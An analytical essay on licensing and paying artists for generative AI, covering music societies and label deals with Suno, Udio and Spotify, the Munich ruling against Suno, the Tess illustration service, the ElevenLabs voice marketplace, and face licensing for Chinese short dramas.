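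Suno's annual recurring revenue had passed $300 million by February 2026, according to Axios. If the 30 percent applied to all of it, songwriters and publishers would share roughly $90 million a year. The U.S. Copyright Office's figure for a commercially useful music model was at least a million songs, so each song would earn at most about $90. A songwriter with ten songs in the model would get at most $900, before the publisher took a share. This estimate is high, because GEMA's licence covers only Germany and net income is smaller than revenue.

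GEMA also sells a ready-made dataset of about 178,000 sound files, with the rights to both compositions and recordings. The dataset's first customer was Klangio, whose software turns recordings into sheet music. GEMA aims the dataset at tools like this because agreement is easier when a tool's output doesn't compete with the music it was trained on.

GEMA sued Suno, and on 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour over six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". Suno had trained on the songs in the United States, and the judges applied American law to that copying and found no fair use. They also held that the model itself contained copies, since users could get the songs out of it. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared this to an MP3, a compressed file that loses some detail but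 still holds the song.

According to laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026), the ruling isn't final and the court hasn't decided on damages, but Suno has to disclose information about its profits. GEMA won a similar case against OpenAI over song lyrics in November 2025, and OpenAI has appealed. A society can bring lawsuits that few songwriters could pay for on their own, in these cases against two of the best-funded companies in the field. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* presents the Suno ruling as a precedent for the society's more than 100,000 members.

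But the six songs were famous, and Suno's versions closely matched their melody, harmony and rhythm. A new song that merely sounds like the same writer's work would be much harder to challenge. The ruling strengthens songwriters' claim to be paid when their songs are used for training, but it gives their style almost no protection.

### The record companies' deals

Record companies don't need a society to license in bulk, because their contracts already give them the rights to thousands of artists' recordings. Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest, sued the AI music services Udio and Suno in June 2024. Some of those lawsuits have since ended in licences. The table shows who makes the choices under the main deals.

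| Service and partners | Training | Output | Can users take songs elsewhere? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Udio, with Universal, Warner, Merlin and Kobalt | Companies license the music | Artists and songwriters opt in | No | New service still to come in September 2026 |
| Suno, with Warner | Warner chose the music | Artists opt in to future products | Yes, with a monthly limit on downloads | v6 released in September 2026 |
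| Suno, with Believe | Artists and labels opt in | Separate opt-in to future products | Yes, with the same limit | Music being added from September 2026 |
| Klay, with Universal, Sony and Warner | Companies license the music | No individual choice announced | Not announced | Still to come in September 2026 |
| Spotify, with Universal, Merlin, Kobalt and Believe | Not announced | Artists opt in | Not announced | Planned for early 2027 |

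Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner followed in November. Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, and the publisher Kobalt signed deals with Udio in 2026. Subscribers to Udio's new service will be able to make remixes, covers and new songs with the voices of artists and the compositions of songwriters who opt in. It is less clear whether artists and songwriters can also choose if their work is used for training. Music Business Worldwide's *After Universal, Warner, and Merlin deals, now Udio inks licensing agreement* (2026) says that the service will train on authorised music from Kobalt's catalogue, but "authorised" could mean that each songwriter agreed or only that the publisher did.

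Udio is a closed service, so it doesn't have to rely on customers' promises about where they will publish a song. After the Universal deal, it also planned to use filters and fingerprinting, which recognises known recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*. In July 2026 it added copy protection to its streams (Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform*, 2026). A listener can still record the sound from a speaker, but the recording is less useful to someone who wants to release it. The protection also limits honest customers, since a film-maker can't use a soundtrack that has to stay on Udio.

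Suno continued to offer downloads when it settled with Warner in November 2025, and disagreement over downloads is a main reason Universal hasn't settled with Suno. The Warner deal promised artists and songwriters full control over the use of their names, voices, likenesses and compositions in new AI music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*. That promise covers the music Suno generates. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said of the training of v6, the models Suno released on 9 September 2026, that "Warner has basically figured out which music to hand over" (quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models*, 2026).

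The French company Believe distributes music for independent artists and owns TuneCore. Suno's models use music only from Believe artists and labels that choose to participate, and joining the later products is a separate choice, according to Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models*. A singer who self-releases through TuneCore may therefore have had more say over the use of their music in v6 than a Warner star.

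Suno has shared revenue with its partners since the launch and lets them decide how to distribute it. Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, concludes that labels get paid now while artists wait for products that don't exist yet. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff that the company's artists and songwriters would share in the revenue from Suno's more than two million paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* (2026). The two accounts may be compatible, but the financial terms are secret. Constantin also notes that Suno hasn't said which catalogues it used, so an artist can't easily check which songs were included or how much Suno paid.

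Suno calls its planned opt-in products for individual artists the second phase. The singer Ali Gatie has already let fans remix original songs on Suno by changing the lyrics and production. He told Axios that it would be a great benefit if artists could earn money from it.

Klay, a Los Angeles start-up, signed licensing deals with all three major music companies and their publishing arms in November 2025. It says it trains its model entirely on licensed music, and it plans a service that lets listeners alter existing songs. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Sony and Warner strike licensing deals with new AI music platform* does not mention any choice for individual artists. In September, Kyncl listed Klay and Udio among the partners whose products were still to come, and neither product seems to have launched since.

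Spotify plans to let paying subscribers make AI covers and remixes of songs by artists who have opted in. The tool may launch in the first quarter of 2027 and cost $4 to $5 a month on top of a subscription, according to the Financial Times report summarised in Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026). Artists will decide for themselves even if their label has licensed its catalogue. Believe, which signed in October, will first ask artists whether they want to hear about AI programmes at all, then whether they want to join this one. Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify’s AI Remix Tool* (2026) points out that the companies haven't announced royalty rates, so artists can't yet judge what they are agreeing to.

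Under the proposed plan, royalties would go to the artists behind the original song. Yet one example in the report is a version that sounds like a cover by a different artist. If subscribers can choose a real singer for that cover, the singer contributes a voice and should be asked and paid too. It is unclear from the reported plan whether that would happen.

An opt-in can also be broader than it sounds. Symphonic, a distributor for independent musicians, signed a training deal in November 2026 with Sonilo, a start-up that generates soundtracks for videos. Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) examined the general terms of Symphonic's AI programme. Artists get 80 percent of the net revenue that Symphonic collects, with no guaranteed minimum. They have to include their whole account, so they can't try AI licensing with just one old song.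 They also can't freely leave during their distribution contract, and licences that Symphonic has already issued can continue afterwards.

### Artists who hold back

Spotify and Universal have been meeting artists individually to persuade them to join the remix tool. One anonymous source familiar with the plans told the Financial Times that today's major stars have been harder to sign than some veteran acts, which would fit their incentives. Spotify's co-chief executive, Gustav Söderström, has presented the tool as income for artists from the 1980s and 1990s, who otherwise have to hope that another musician will cover their songs. These artists may have little new work for a remix to compete with. A current star has an album to promote and a public image to protect, and may not want thousands of altered versions in circulation.

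Others object on principle. Olivia Rodrigo, who is signed to Universal, said in October that she would never use AI in her music and called this a "hard line". She was talking about her own recordings, not Spotify's tool, so she might still let fans remix them. Money is another worry. When Universal settled with Udio, Irving Azoff, the artist manager who founded the Music Artists Coalition, warned that companies would talk about partnership while artists got scraps.

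Some companies are holding back too. Sony was still suing Udio in April and Suno in September, and at the end of October Spotify was still negotiating with Sony and Warner. Söderström has said Spotify doesn't need every major company, or every artist, before it launches.

That leaves individual artists with limited leverage over the service, although their refusals have some effect. Brody said that many of the improvements in v6 came from its design and tuning, not the music it trained on. If so, Suno loses very little when one singer stays out. Refusals matter more to fans, because those who want a current star will find veterans on the licensed service, while the unlicensed tools will still offer the star.

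### Measuring each contributor's share

Music societies can divide their money because each song has a database entry and they can count each play. Even so, a lot of money isn't matched to the people who are owed it. When the United States set up a central body to pay songwriters for streaming, the streaming services handed it $424 million in unmatched royalties.

Style has no such database, and an AI song doesn't play any of the songs that shaped it. One way to define a song's contribution is as the difference between a model trained with it and one trained without it. But when a model is trained on a million songs, removing one usually changes almost nothing. Nearly every song would therefore get a share close to zero, even though the model would be worthless if all of them were removed.

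The problem is clearer when songs are similar. Suppose a service can earn €100 from ballads if it has trained on ballad A, ballad B or both, and nothing if it has trained on neither. Removing either ballad alone would not reduce that income, so each ballad's measured contribution is zero and nobody gets the €100.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a solution to this kind of problem in 1953. His method is to add the contributors one at a time, record how much value each one adds, and average the results over every possible order. For example, if A comes first, A adds €100 and B adds nothing, and if B comes first, the amounts are reversed. Each gets €50, and the shares add up to the full €100. The exact calculation needs a result for every combination of songs. Twenty songs have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, and each would need its own trained model.

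Attribution companies therefore have to estimate for any sizeable catalogue. Stim requires its licensees to use an attribution company and named the start-up Sureel as its preferred provider. It calls the method "relatively new and untested" and at first wants monthly reports to evaluate. Yu and Liu found similar tracing unreliable in their tests on music models.

The estimates also need to come from a neutral party. CISAC praised Stim's licence for relying on a neutral third party, but in June 2026 Warner agreed to buy Sureel, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI*. Warner says that Sureel will keep operating as a standalone platform, but a company that owns a large share of the world's recordings would still own the software that estimates how much each recording is worth. Publishing the method, letting outsiders test it and giving songwriters a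 right to challenge results would help.

Societies can avoid attribution by choosing a simpler rule. Stim divides the money for training equally among all the songs in the licence, so €1,000 for 1,000 songs would give each song €1. If the society divided the money by streams, a song with half of all streams would earn €500 and the others would earn about 50 cents each on average. Neither rule measures a song's influence on the model, but people can understand both rules and check the sums.

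Remix tools avoid the problem in another way, because the subscriber picks a song before the AI changes it. Spotify can count that choice much as it counts a play, and it plans to credit plays of the remix to the original. A service that sells named voices can count the customer's choice of voice in the same way. The problem arises only when the customer names nobody, as in a request for a sad country ballad about a truck, and the result draws a little on thousands of people.

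### Illustrators

A music service can license much of the world's popular recorded music by signing three large companies and a few agents for independent labels, but an image service has no similarly short list of rights holders to sign. Many illustrators are freelancers who sell to publishers, advertisers and fans, and their clients may own the pictures, as Hollie Mengert's clients did. Visual artists have societies, such as DACS in Britain, which passes on money from the photocopying of books and magazines. These societies don't control access to illustration the way record companies control access to hit songs, so an AI company loses little by ignoring them.

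Stock picture libraries are the closest equivalent to a record label. Adobe trained its image generator Firefly largely on pictures from Adobe Stock, and pays the contributors a bonus. In 2023 some contributors complained that they had no chance to refuse, because Adobe considered its existing upload terms broad enough to cover the training. They were paid, as in a collective scheme, but had no society in which to vote.

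Spain tried to fill the gap by law. In November 2024 its culture ministry proposed extended collective licences for training AI models, which would have let societies license the works of people who hadn't joined. Artists' groups objected, and the ministry withdrew the plan in January 2025. Many illustrators evidently preferred going unpaid to having their work licensed without their permission.

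### The case for licensing together

Collective schemes are still useful, especially to people who would earn very little alone. Suppose a contract costs €200 in time and advice, and an AI company would pay an illustrator €50 a year for training. The contract would take four years to cover its cost, and the company would have to negotiate separately with every other illustrator. If a society instead spent €50,000 negotiating for 10,000 illustrators, the cost would be €5 each.

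Collective licensing would also help small AI companies. Suno can afford to negotiate with Warner, but a start-up like Songfox would struggle to. Without a licensing society, it would have to choose between scraping music and giving up. If only the largest companies could afford licenses, artists would have fewer buyers. However, Venable notes that the US Copyright Office has recommended letting voluntary markets develop before lawmakers impose a general scheme.

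A society can also refuse more effectively than its members could alone. GEMA's lawsuits depend on songwriters having pooled their rights, just as the Equity ballot on digital scanning depended on actors acting together. One illustrator who blocks a crawler makes no difference to a model trained on two billion pictures, but the developer might find it worthwhile to negotiate with a body that withholds the work of 100,000.

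The most workable arrangement would probably use different rules for training and output. A society could license training, with a right to leave out individual works, and share the money by a simple published rule. Imitating a named person's voice or style would need that person's own agreement. Stim's licence already handles training this way, though this has kept its catalogue small, and Spotify's tool is meant to require something like individual agreement for imitation.

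Simple rules have worked before for uses that nobody could count. In 1965 West Germany began charging a levy on tape recorders, because people were copying music at home and the music societies could not know which songs they copied. The levy went to the societies, which divided it by estimate. A levy on image generators could pay illustrators in a similar way, perhaps according to how much work they had published. It would also pay illustrators who had wanted to refuse, without letting them stop the copying.

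## What people who opt in gain and lose

People who join a licensing service choose to, usually because they expect to earn more than they give up, whereas a levy would pay illustrators whether or not they wanted to take part. Two services with similar terms had very different results. Tess sold images in illustrators' styles and closed after 20 months. ElevenLabs sells speech in replicas of people's voices and has paid those people more than $22 million.

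### Tess

Kapwing, a company that makes online video-editing software, launched Tess in May 2024. The company fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on drawings each illustrator submitted and listed the model in a public catalogue. Subscribers paid for access, and illustrators received 50 percent of the revenue from their model. Illustrators could also use their model free for their own work, and about a quarter did, according to Tess.Design's retrospective, *Learnings from Paying Artists Royalties for AI-Generated Art*.

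Tess told customers that they could trace every image to one consenting artist, but the artist's consent covered only the fine-tuning. The base model, Stable Diffusion, had already been trained on pictures whose makers had not consented.

The company hoped to sell to publishers that wanted AI pictures but feared copyright lawsuits. With the law firm Fenwick, it argued that an image remade in an illustrator's style was a derivative work, as a film of a novel is, so the illustrator would own the copyright and could license it to the customer. This argument was optimistic, because copyright doesn't protect style and American courts have refused copyright for pictures that an AI system produced on its own.

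Tess approached 11 illustration agencies, and none agreed to take part. Over about six weeks it then emailed 325 illustrators, many of whom drew for magazines like *The New Yorker*. About 163 never replied, 73 refused, 68 showed some interest without committing, and 21, or 6.5 percent, joined. This probably understates how many illustrators would accept a licence, since some may never have read an email from a company they didn't know, but more than three people refused for every one who joined. Illustrators who joined later brought the total to about 37.

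Some of those who refused opposed AI altogether. One wrote, "There is no such thing as ethical AI, full stop." Others thought people should make art by hand, whatever the pay. Some worried that their style would lose value if anyone could use it, or that a customer they objected to, such as a cigarette brand, would use it. Others feared their colleagues' reaction, having seen artists "get fried when they say they're interested in AI". Tess could have addressed the worry about cigarette brands with better controls, but a higher royalty would have done little to address the other objections.

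The illustrators who joined mostly wanted passive income, were curious about AI, or hoped to hand off routine jobs such as gift tags and wine labels. They earned very little from customers. Half of the $12,172 that Tess took in from 142 customers, split among 37 illustrators, comes to about $164 each, or $8 a month. But Tess had paid them $18,000 in advances, ranging from $300 to $4,000, and nobody's royalties exceeded their advance. The illustrators therefore did better than the company, which lost about $7,000 before counting its staff's time. With sales this low, they probably didn't lose many commissions to their own models either.

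The retrospective gives three reasons for Tess's closure in January 2026. A large American media company came close to signing a contract, but its lawyers stopped the deal because courts hadn't settled how copyright applies to AI. Tess had counted on its illustrators for publicity, but they didn't promote it while other artists were attacking AI online. Kapwing also wanted its staff back on its main product, and the free computing credits that had subsidised Tess had run out.

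The legal explanation seems incomplete, because the image generator Midjourney faced the same uncertainty and still attracted customers. Tess's main selling point was permission to use a style, which the law doesn't require. Publishers worried about lawsuits could avoid AI, and the rest could get similar pictures elsewhere. Even so, The Verge's *Is paying artists enough to convince them to embrace AI?* describes a new wave of start-ups, including the video service Pippa, that market themselves as more ethical than their competitors.

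### ElevenLabs' voice marketplace

People who share their voices through ElevenLabs had earned $11 million by November 2025 and more than $22 million six months later. The company says more than 10,400 people earn money on the platform, so the average is about $2,100 each. In the latest six months, it was about $1,060, or $176 a month.

Most of them have probably earned much less than the average. A few high earners can raise the average a lot, and the company's count presumably leaves out anyone whose voice no customer has chosen. In March 2024 the top earner made about $4,000 a month, according to ElevenLabs' *How much do voice actors make?*. Stripe's *Behind the scenes*, a customer story from the company that handles the payments, reports that some top earners made more than $10,000 a month when total payouts had just passed $4 million. Ten people earning $10,000 a month for a year would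 have received $1.2 million of that total.

If the 100 most popular people had earned half of the $22 million, they would have averaged $110,000 each, and the other 10,300 would have averaged about $1,070. Earnings are probably uneven within that larger group too, so the median person might have made a few hundred dollars or less. ElevenLabs hasn't announced the median.

The rates also suggest that most people earn little. In a 2025 guide, ElevenLabs gave a default rate of about 3 cents per 1,000 characters, so a ten-minute script of 9,000 characters earns 27 cents. Uploading a professional clone requires a $22 monthly subscription, though the person can downgrade after uploading. It takes 82 such scripts to earn back one month's fee. Especially good or unusual voices can earn up to 20 cents per 1,000 characters.

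ElevenLabs puts the usual fee for recording an audiobook at about $250 per finished hour. An hour of generated speech contains about 54,000 characters and pays $1.62 at the default rate, so customers would have to generate about 154 hours for the narrator to earn as much as from one recorded hour. The narrator does no extra work for those hours, and a voice replica can read for hundreds of customers at once, which explains both the low hourly pay and the high earnings of popular voices.

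The company's announcement profiles three people. Jessica Anne Bogart, a voice actor in animated series, has earned more from the marketplace than from her previous five years of acting. Simon Patrick, who publishes his daughter's novels, makes a full-time living from a British male voice, and his daughter gave up her day job with the help of income from her own voice. Brad Barlow, a radio host in Idaho, has 20 voices in the catalogue, but the announcement doesn't include his earnings and mostly describes how he uses the service to make his station's advertisements and promotions.

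These stories show that some people do very well, but not how common that is, since a company promoting its marketplace will pick its successes. The 2025 guide described the income more modestly, as "Maybe not enough to quit your job (yet)".

Patrick found that producing an audiobook cost more than $3,000, and ElevenLabs now puts the cost at under $100 for independent authors who use its voices. A 70,000-word novel has roughly 400,000 characters, so the narrator whose voice is used would get about $12 at the default rate. That is extra income if the author couldn't have afforded to hire a narrator, because the audiobook wouldn't otherwise exist. But if the author would have hired one, somebody has lost most of a $3,000 job.

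People who want to leave may have to wait out the notice period they chose. Setting one is optional, but it must be at least three months, according to ElevenLabs' *What is a notice period?*. A narrator who chose the two-year maximum and withdrew in January 2027 would disappear from the catalogue that day, but existing customers could keep generating new speech until January 2029. By contrast, ElevenLabs' contract lets the company remove a voice at any time without notice.

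ElevenLabs succeeded where Tess failed partly because its customers, such as audiobook makers, needed a voice anyway, and its catalogue comes with a cheap, convenient tool for producing speech. Most customers probably want a warm British narrator rather than Simon Patrick in particular. His income is good evidence that people will sell replicas if the pay is attractive, but weaker evidence that customers will pay extra for a specific person's likeness.

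### What buyers will pay for

Experiments suggest that buyers care whether the artist gets paid. *Generative AI and Artists* (Wang, Bell and colleagues, 2023) examined how people use artists' names in image generators and what buyers think of the results. According to *AI Art*, an account from Goizueta Business School at Emory University, where one of the researchers works, the team searched millions of Stable Diffusion prompts and found that users often named artists, most often Greg Rutkowski. The team then used a model to predict how people would rate the pictures, and found that naming an artist made a picture more appealing.

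In further experiments, the team had Midjourney draw subjects such as Willy Wonka in the styles of artists including Frida Kahlo, and asked people to consider buying the pictures as T-shirts or wall art. People valued a picture more when they understood the artist would receive money. They also preferred paying artists for each use to paying them a flat fee for training.

An earlier version, *What's in a Name?* (2023), estimated the value of an artist's style through conjoint analysis. In this method, people choose between products that differ in price and other features, and researchers use the choices to work out what each feature is worth. If people chose a $22 shirt in a named artist's style as often as an otherwise identical $20 shirt, the style would be worth about $2 to them.

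People may be more generous in an experiment than in a shop. In another study, described by its researchers in Stuff (2025), more than 650 people could read a story ChatGPT wrote in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. People said they preferred human writing, but most spent as much time and money on the story when it was labelled as AI-written. The study didn't test payment to artists, but it is a reason to doubt what buyers say about their principles. The artists in the Emory experiments were also well known, and most were dead, so those results may not apply to an unknown illustrator.

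Tess paid artists in the way the buyers in the experiments preferred, and found 142 customers in 20 months. This isn't a clean test either, because Tess was aimed mainly at publishers, whose readers can't tell whether the artist behind a blog illustration got a royalty. Someone choosing a T-shirt, by contrast, can feel good about the royalty or tell a friend about it.

Consent also doesn't remove the stigma of AI. Listeners in research described by ProMarket (2026) enjoyed AI-generated music, and even preferred it, until they learned where it came from. In experiments at Columbia Business School, people valued art labelled as a joint work of a human and AI more than art by AI alone, but less than art by a human. Horton, one of the researchers, thinks artists could charge more by stressing that they work without AI. An illustrator who sells a style licence will find that harder, because customers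 can't be sure that a new picture in the style is the illustrator's own work.

### What artists say they want

Pay matters less to many artists than licensing services assume. Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues surveyed 459 artists in 2023 for *Foregrounding Artist Opinions*. About 80 percent thought developers should have to disclose in detail which art they train on. About 62 percent saw AI models as a threat to people who work in art, 45 percent saw them as a positive development for the field, and 22 percent held both views.

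When asked what would be fair compensation for training, 51 percent of the artists chose answers saying they didn't need to be paid but cared who profited. The most common answer, chosen by 23 percent, was that the artist didn't need to profit but didn't want for-profit companies to do so. Tess and ElevenLabs couldn't satisfy these artists by raising their rates, because both are for-profit companies. A licence limited to non-commercial projects might interest them, but would earn a platform little money.

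The survey has weaknesses. Roughly half the artists came from social media, flyers at the University of Vermont and the researchers' contacts, and the rest from a commercial panel. All of them were self-identified artists, so some may not depend on art for a living, and people with other jobs can more easily do without payment. The artists also weren't choosing between real offers, unlike the illustrators Tess approached, few of whom were persuaded by money.

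### Celebrities and short-drama actors

Famous people get better terms. PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History's Most Famous Voices* reports that customers of the company's marketplace for celebrity voices, such as Stan Lee's, Thomas Edison's and Mark Twain's, must describe their project, audience and intended use. The rights holder must approve the request and sign terms before ElevenLabs generates any audio. Ordinary narrators in the Voice Library give a standing permission instead. It would be hard to review each request for a replica that earns 27 cents a script, so these narrators, who have the least power to negotiate, also have the least control over how their voices are used.

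In China, producers of short dramas are buying replicas of actors at every level of fame. These series are made for phones and usually have dozens of episodes, each a few minutes long. The actress Joey Wang, who became famous in *A Chinese Ghost Story* in 1987, licensed her younger likeness to a video game company in July 2026. The deal is limited to three years and a specific age range, and Chinese media reported a seven-figure fee, according to *As AI Takes Over Micro-Dramas, Will Actors Have to Sell Their Likenesses* (Tang, 2026). Wang retired from acting in 2004, so the replica won't take roles away from her.

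Dai Zongqi, a 33-year-old working actress, was offered 500 yuan (about $74) for a year's use of her face. The casting director gave her a standard contract and wouldn't discuss its terms. Dai said actors were undercutting one another, "like a vegetable market without price controls". Unknown actors typically get 500 to 1,500 yuan per project, and buyers can get 50 faces for 10,000 yuan, or 200 yuan each, with permanent rights to use them in one drama.

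Producers mostly use the faces for minor roles. A director interviewed for *开价数百到上千元 AI短剧催生“买脸”生意* (朱, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, said a drama may have five or six leads but need a dozen or more supporting characters. Viewers tire of the same AI-generated faces, so producers buy real ones from students, neighbours and extras. An unknown person's replica has little value beyond variety, and another unfamiliar face would work about as well.

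Even people willing to sell at these prices may find no buyer. Several Chinese platforms let anyone license their face, set a price and choose acceptable roles, such as villains or romantic leads, and take about 30 percent. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Users Find Little Money in ‘Selling’ Their Faces to AI* (2026) found that many people who had joined months earlier had received few or no requests. Sellers have to accept each use within 24 hours, which gives them more control than ElevenLabs gives its narrators, but this helps little if they get no requests. Wang Jinlin, a fashion model who had received none after about five months, valued the platform mainly because it might flag unauthorised use of her picture.

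Selling a face can still be a reasonable choice for someone with no other work. Long Lyu, who runs operations at a likeness-licensing platform, argued that a licence at least gives people some income as drama production and advertising budgets shrink, according to The Next Web's *The AI that took their jobs is now renting their faces*. More than 90 percent of the 430,000 short dramas released in China in the first eight months of 2026 were AI-generated, Sixth Tone reported. A live-action series costs at least 500,000 yuan, while an AI version can cost as little as 200,000. But an actor who sells because the acting jobs have gone has little freedom to refuse.

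### Lost commissions, reputation and hostility

The biggest risk of joining is losing work to the replica. Liu, a casting agent in Shanghai, told Tang that established actors should be careful because "the more you license, the fewer real roles you'll get". Liu advises unknown actors to sell their likenesses before prices fall. This advice fits the actors' incentives, but it is one agent's view, and Liu may earn money from such sales.

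A replica can also bring in work. Customers who found Bogart's voice in ElevenLabs' catalogue have booked her for live recording sessions, sometimes after making a draft with the replica. This probably works best for well-known people whose range the replica can't fully match. Someone who mostly reads safety instructions has less to offer beyond what the replica does.

The cost of joining is hard to separate from the effect of AI in general. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that after image generators appeared, postings for image-making jobs on a large freelance website fell by 17 percent compared with postings for jobs that AI was unlikely to affect. Illustrators who had never licensed anything were losing work too. If an illustrator joins a service and their commissions then drop by 17 percent, the licence may not have caused any of the drop.

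Licensing can also weaken an artist's reputation. Clients pay more for an illustrator or voice that competitors don't have, and a bank may not build a campaign around a narrator whose replica anyone can hire for a few cents. Newcomers risk never building a reputation. Xing Tang, an extra at China's largest film studio complex, is tempted to sell her likeness but wants audiences to see her as a person, and doubts that she can "become a star by selling my face to AI".

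Unwanted associations are harder for a performer to detect. For *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025) interviewed 20 professional voice actors. They documented voices turning up in erotic content, offensive political messages and memes, as well as concerns about clones in financial scams. The actors had little way to trace a recording after delivering it, and very few had a lawyer or union behind them. One client used an actor's audition recording as the finished product, though it booked the actor for later work. Another refused to confirm that it wouldn't use recordings for AI, and the actor's agent turned down the job, which an actor without an agent might have accepted.

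Sharma and colleagues' cases mostly involve clients who went beyond what the actors had agreed to, so licensed services with identified customers and usage logs should do better. But under ElevenLabs' contract, if a narrator turns on moderation after finding their voice reading something offensive, the change applies only to customers who add the voice later. If the narrator withdraws the voice instead, existing customers keep access until the notice period ends. ElevenLabs could easily apply the stricter setting to everyone, perhaps with a few days' warning.

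Colleagues may also punish people who join. Bogart was the first professional actor to join the marketplace under her real name, according to ElevenLabs, and said she hadn't wanted to "hide behind an alias". An alias protects narrators from hostile colleagues, but it also stops customers from finding them to offer live work. Stars in China have also been wary. In April 2026 the streaming company iQiyi announced a library of more than 100 performers who had agreed to AI projects. Several actors reported to be in it, including Yu Hewei, publicly denied signing any such permission.

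### Two artists with the same choice

Joining a service can be in each artist's financial interest even when it makes artists as a group worse off. Suppose two illustrators with similar styles sell to the same clients, and each earns 100 from commissions. A platform offers each of them a licence. The table shows invented earnings for one of them, the first illustrator.

| Who joins | Commissions | Licence income | Total |
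|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Only the first illustrator | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| Only the rival | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| Both | 55 | 25 | 80 |

If the rival stays out, the first illustrator earns 110 by joining and 100 by refusing. If the rival joins, the first illustrator earns 80 by joining and 65 by refusing. Joining earns more either way, and the rival faces the same figures, so both join and each earns 80. Each would have earned 100 if neither had joined, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

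Each illustrator who joins takes some of the other's clients but doesn't bear that loss. When only one joins, the other loses 35 without having agreed to anything. When both join, each earns 25 in licence income instead of 30, because their replicas compete. Together they earn 160 instead of 200, and some of the 40 they lose goes to the platform and to clients who pay less.

An agreement not to join would help them both, but each would be tempted to break it. A minimum fee for replicas, like the one in SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract, removes much of the temptation if it matches what a live performer would earn, because the replica then no longer undercuts live performers. But two illustrators who agree to stay out can't stop a third from joining, or a hobbyist from copying them both. If free unlicensed models would take 35 from each of them anyway, refusing earns 65. A licence that pays 80 is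 better, but only compared with an income that unlicensed models have already reduced.

The result depends on the figures. Suppose replicas mostly serve people who could never have hired an illustrator, a refuser earns 95 when the other joins, and each earns 105 when both join. Licensing then benefits everyone. Suppose instead that hostility and damage to their reputation reduce each joiner's earnings by another 20. An illustrator then earns 90 by joining alone and 60 if both join, so both refuse. Many of the illustrators who turned Tess down apparently saw their choice this way.

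### How to test the figures

The assumed licence income of 30 is much too high for Tess. An illustrator who earned $30,000 a year from commissions would have made $50,000 during the service's 20 months, so the average royalty of $164 would have added about 0.3 on this scale. For narrators, ElevenLabs puts typical non-union earnings at $40,000 a year, or about $3,330 a month. The recent average payout of $176 adds about 5 on the same scale, although the most popular voices add far more than 30. On present evidence, joining could raise an average narrator's income by 10 percent only if the replica also brought in live work.

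The losses matter more and are harder to measure. A narrator who earns $1.62 per generated hour and $250 per recorded hour comes out ahead if fewer than one in 154 generated hours replaces an hour they would have recorded. But other narrators can lose even when that narrator gains. Suppose customers generate 1,000 hours with a replica, and 20 of those hours replace live recordings, one by the replica's owner and 19 by other narrators. The owner gains $1,620 and loses $250, while the others lose $4,750. If only two of the 1,000 hours replaced recordings, narrators together would earn more than before.

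A platform could estimate how many narration jobs a replica displaces by asking customers what they would have done without it. Some would have hired a narrator, and others would have read the script themselves, used an unlicensed clone or dropped the project. Customers may guess wrongly, so the platform would need to check their answers against what they spent on live recordings before they subscribed.

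A randomised trial would give better evidence than comparing joiners with refusers, because joiners may have had more work to begin with. A platform with a waiting list could admit half the applicants at random, make the rest wait a year, and compare the two groups' total incomes, including commissions. To measure the loss to refusers, the platform would have to open the catalogue to different markets at different times. It could admit narrators with Scottish accents this year and Welsh accents next year, and track bookings for narrators with either accent who never joined. If bookings for Scottish refusers held steady, the assumed fall from 100 to 65 would be wrong.

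Records from existing marketplaces could also help. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) combines evidence from a marketplace for creative goods with a model of who adopts generative AI and how buyers search. Applying the same approach to a service like ElevenLabs would require data on each voice's earnings over time, which the company has but hasn't released.

Prices give some indication of whether earnings fall as more people join. Liu expects face licences in China to get cheaper once producers have enough, and buyers already pay less per face in bulk. So far, ElevenLabs' payouts have risen instead, doubling in six months. But demand for AI speech has been growing quickly, which can hide the effect of competition until growth slows. If the average payout per voice then fell while narrators' live bookings also declined, the result would look much more like the 80 in the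 table than the 110.
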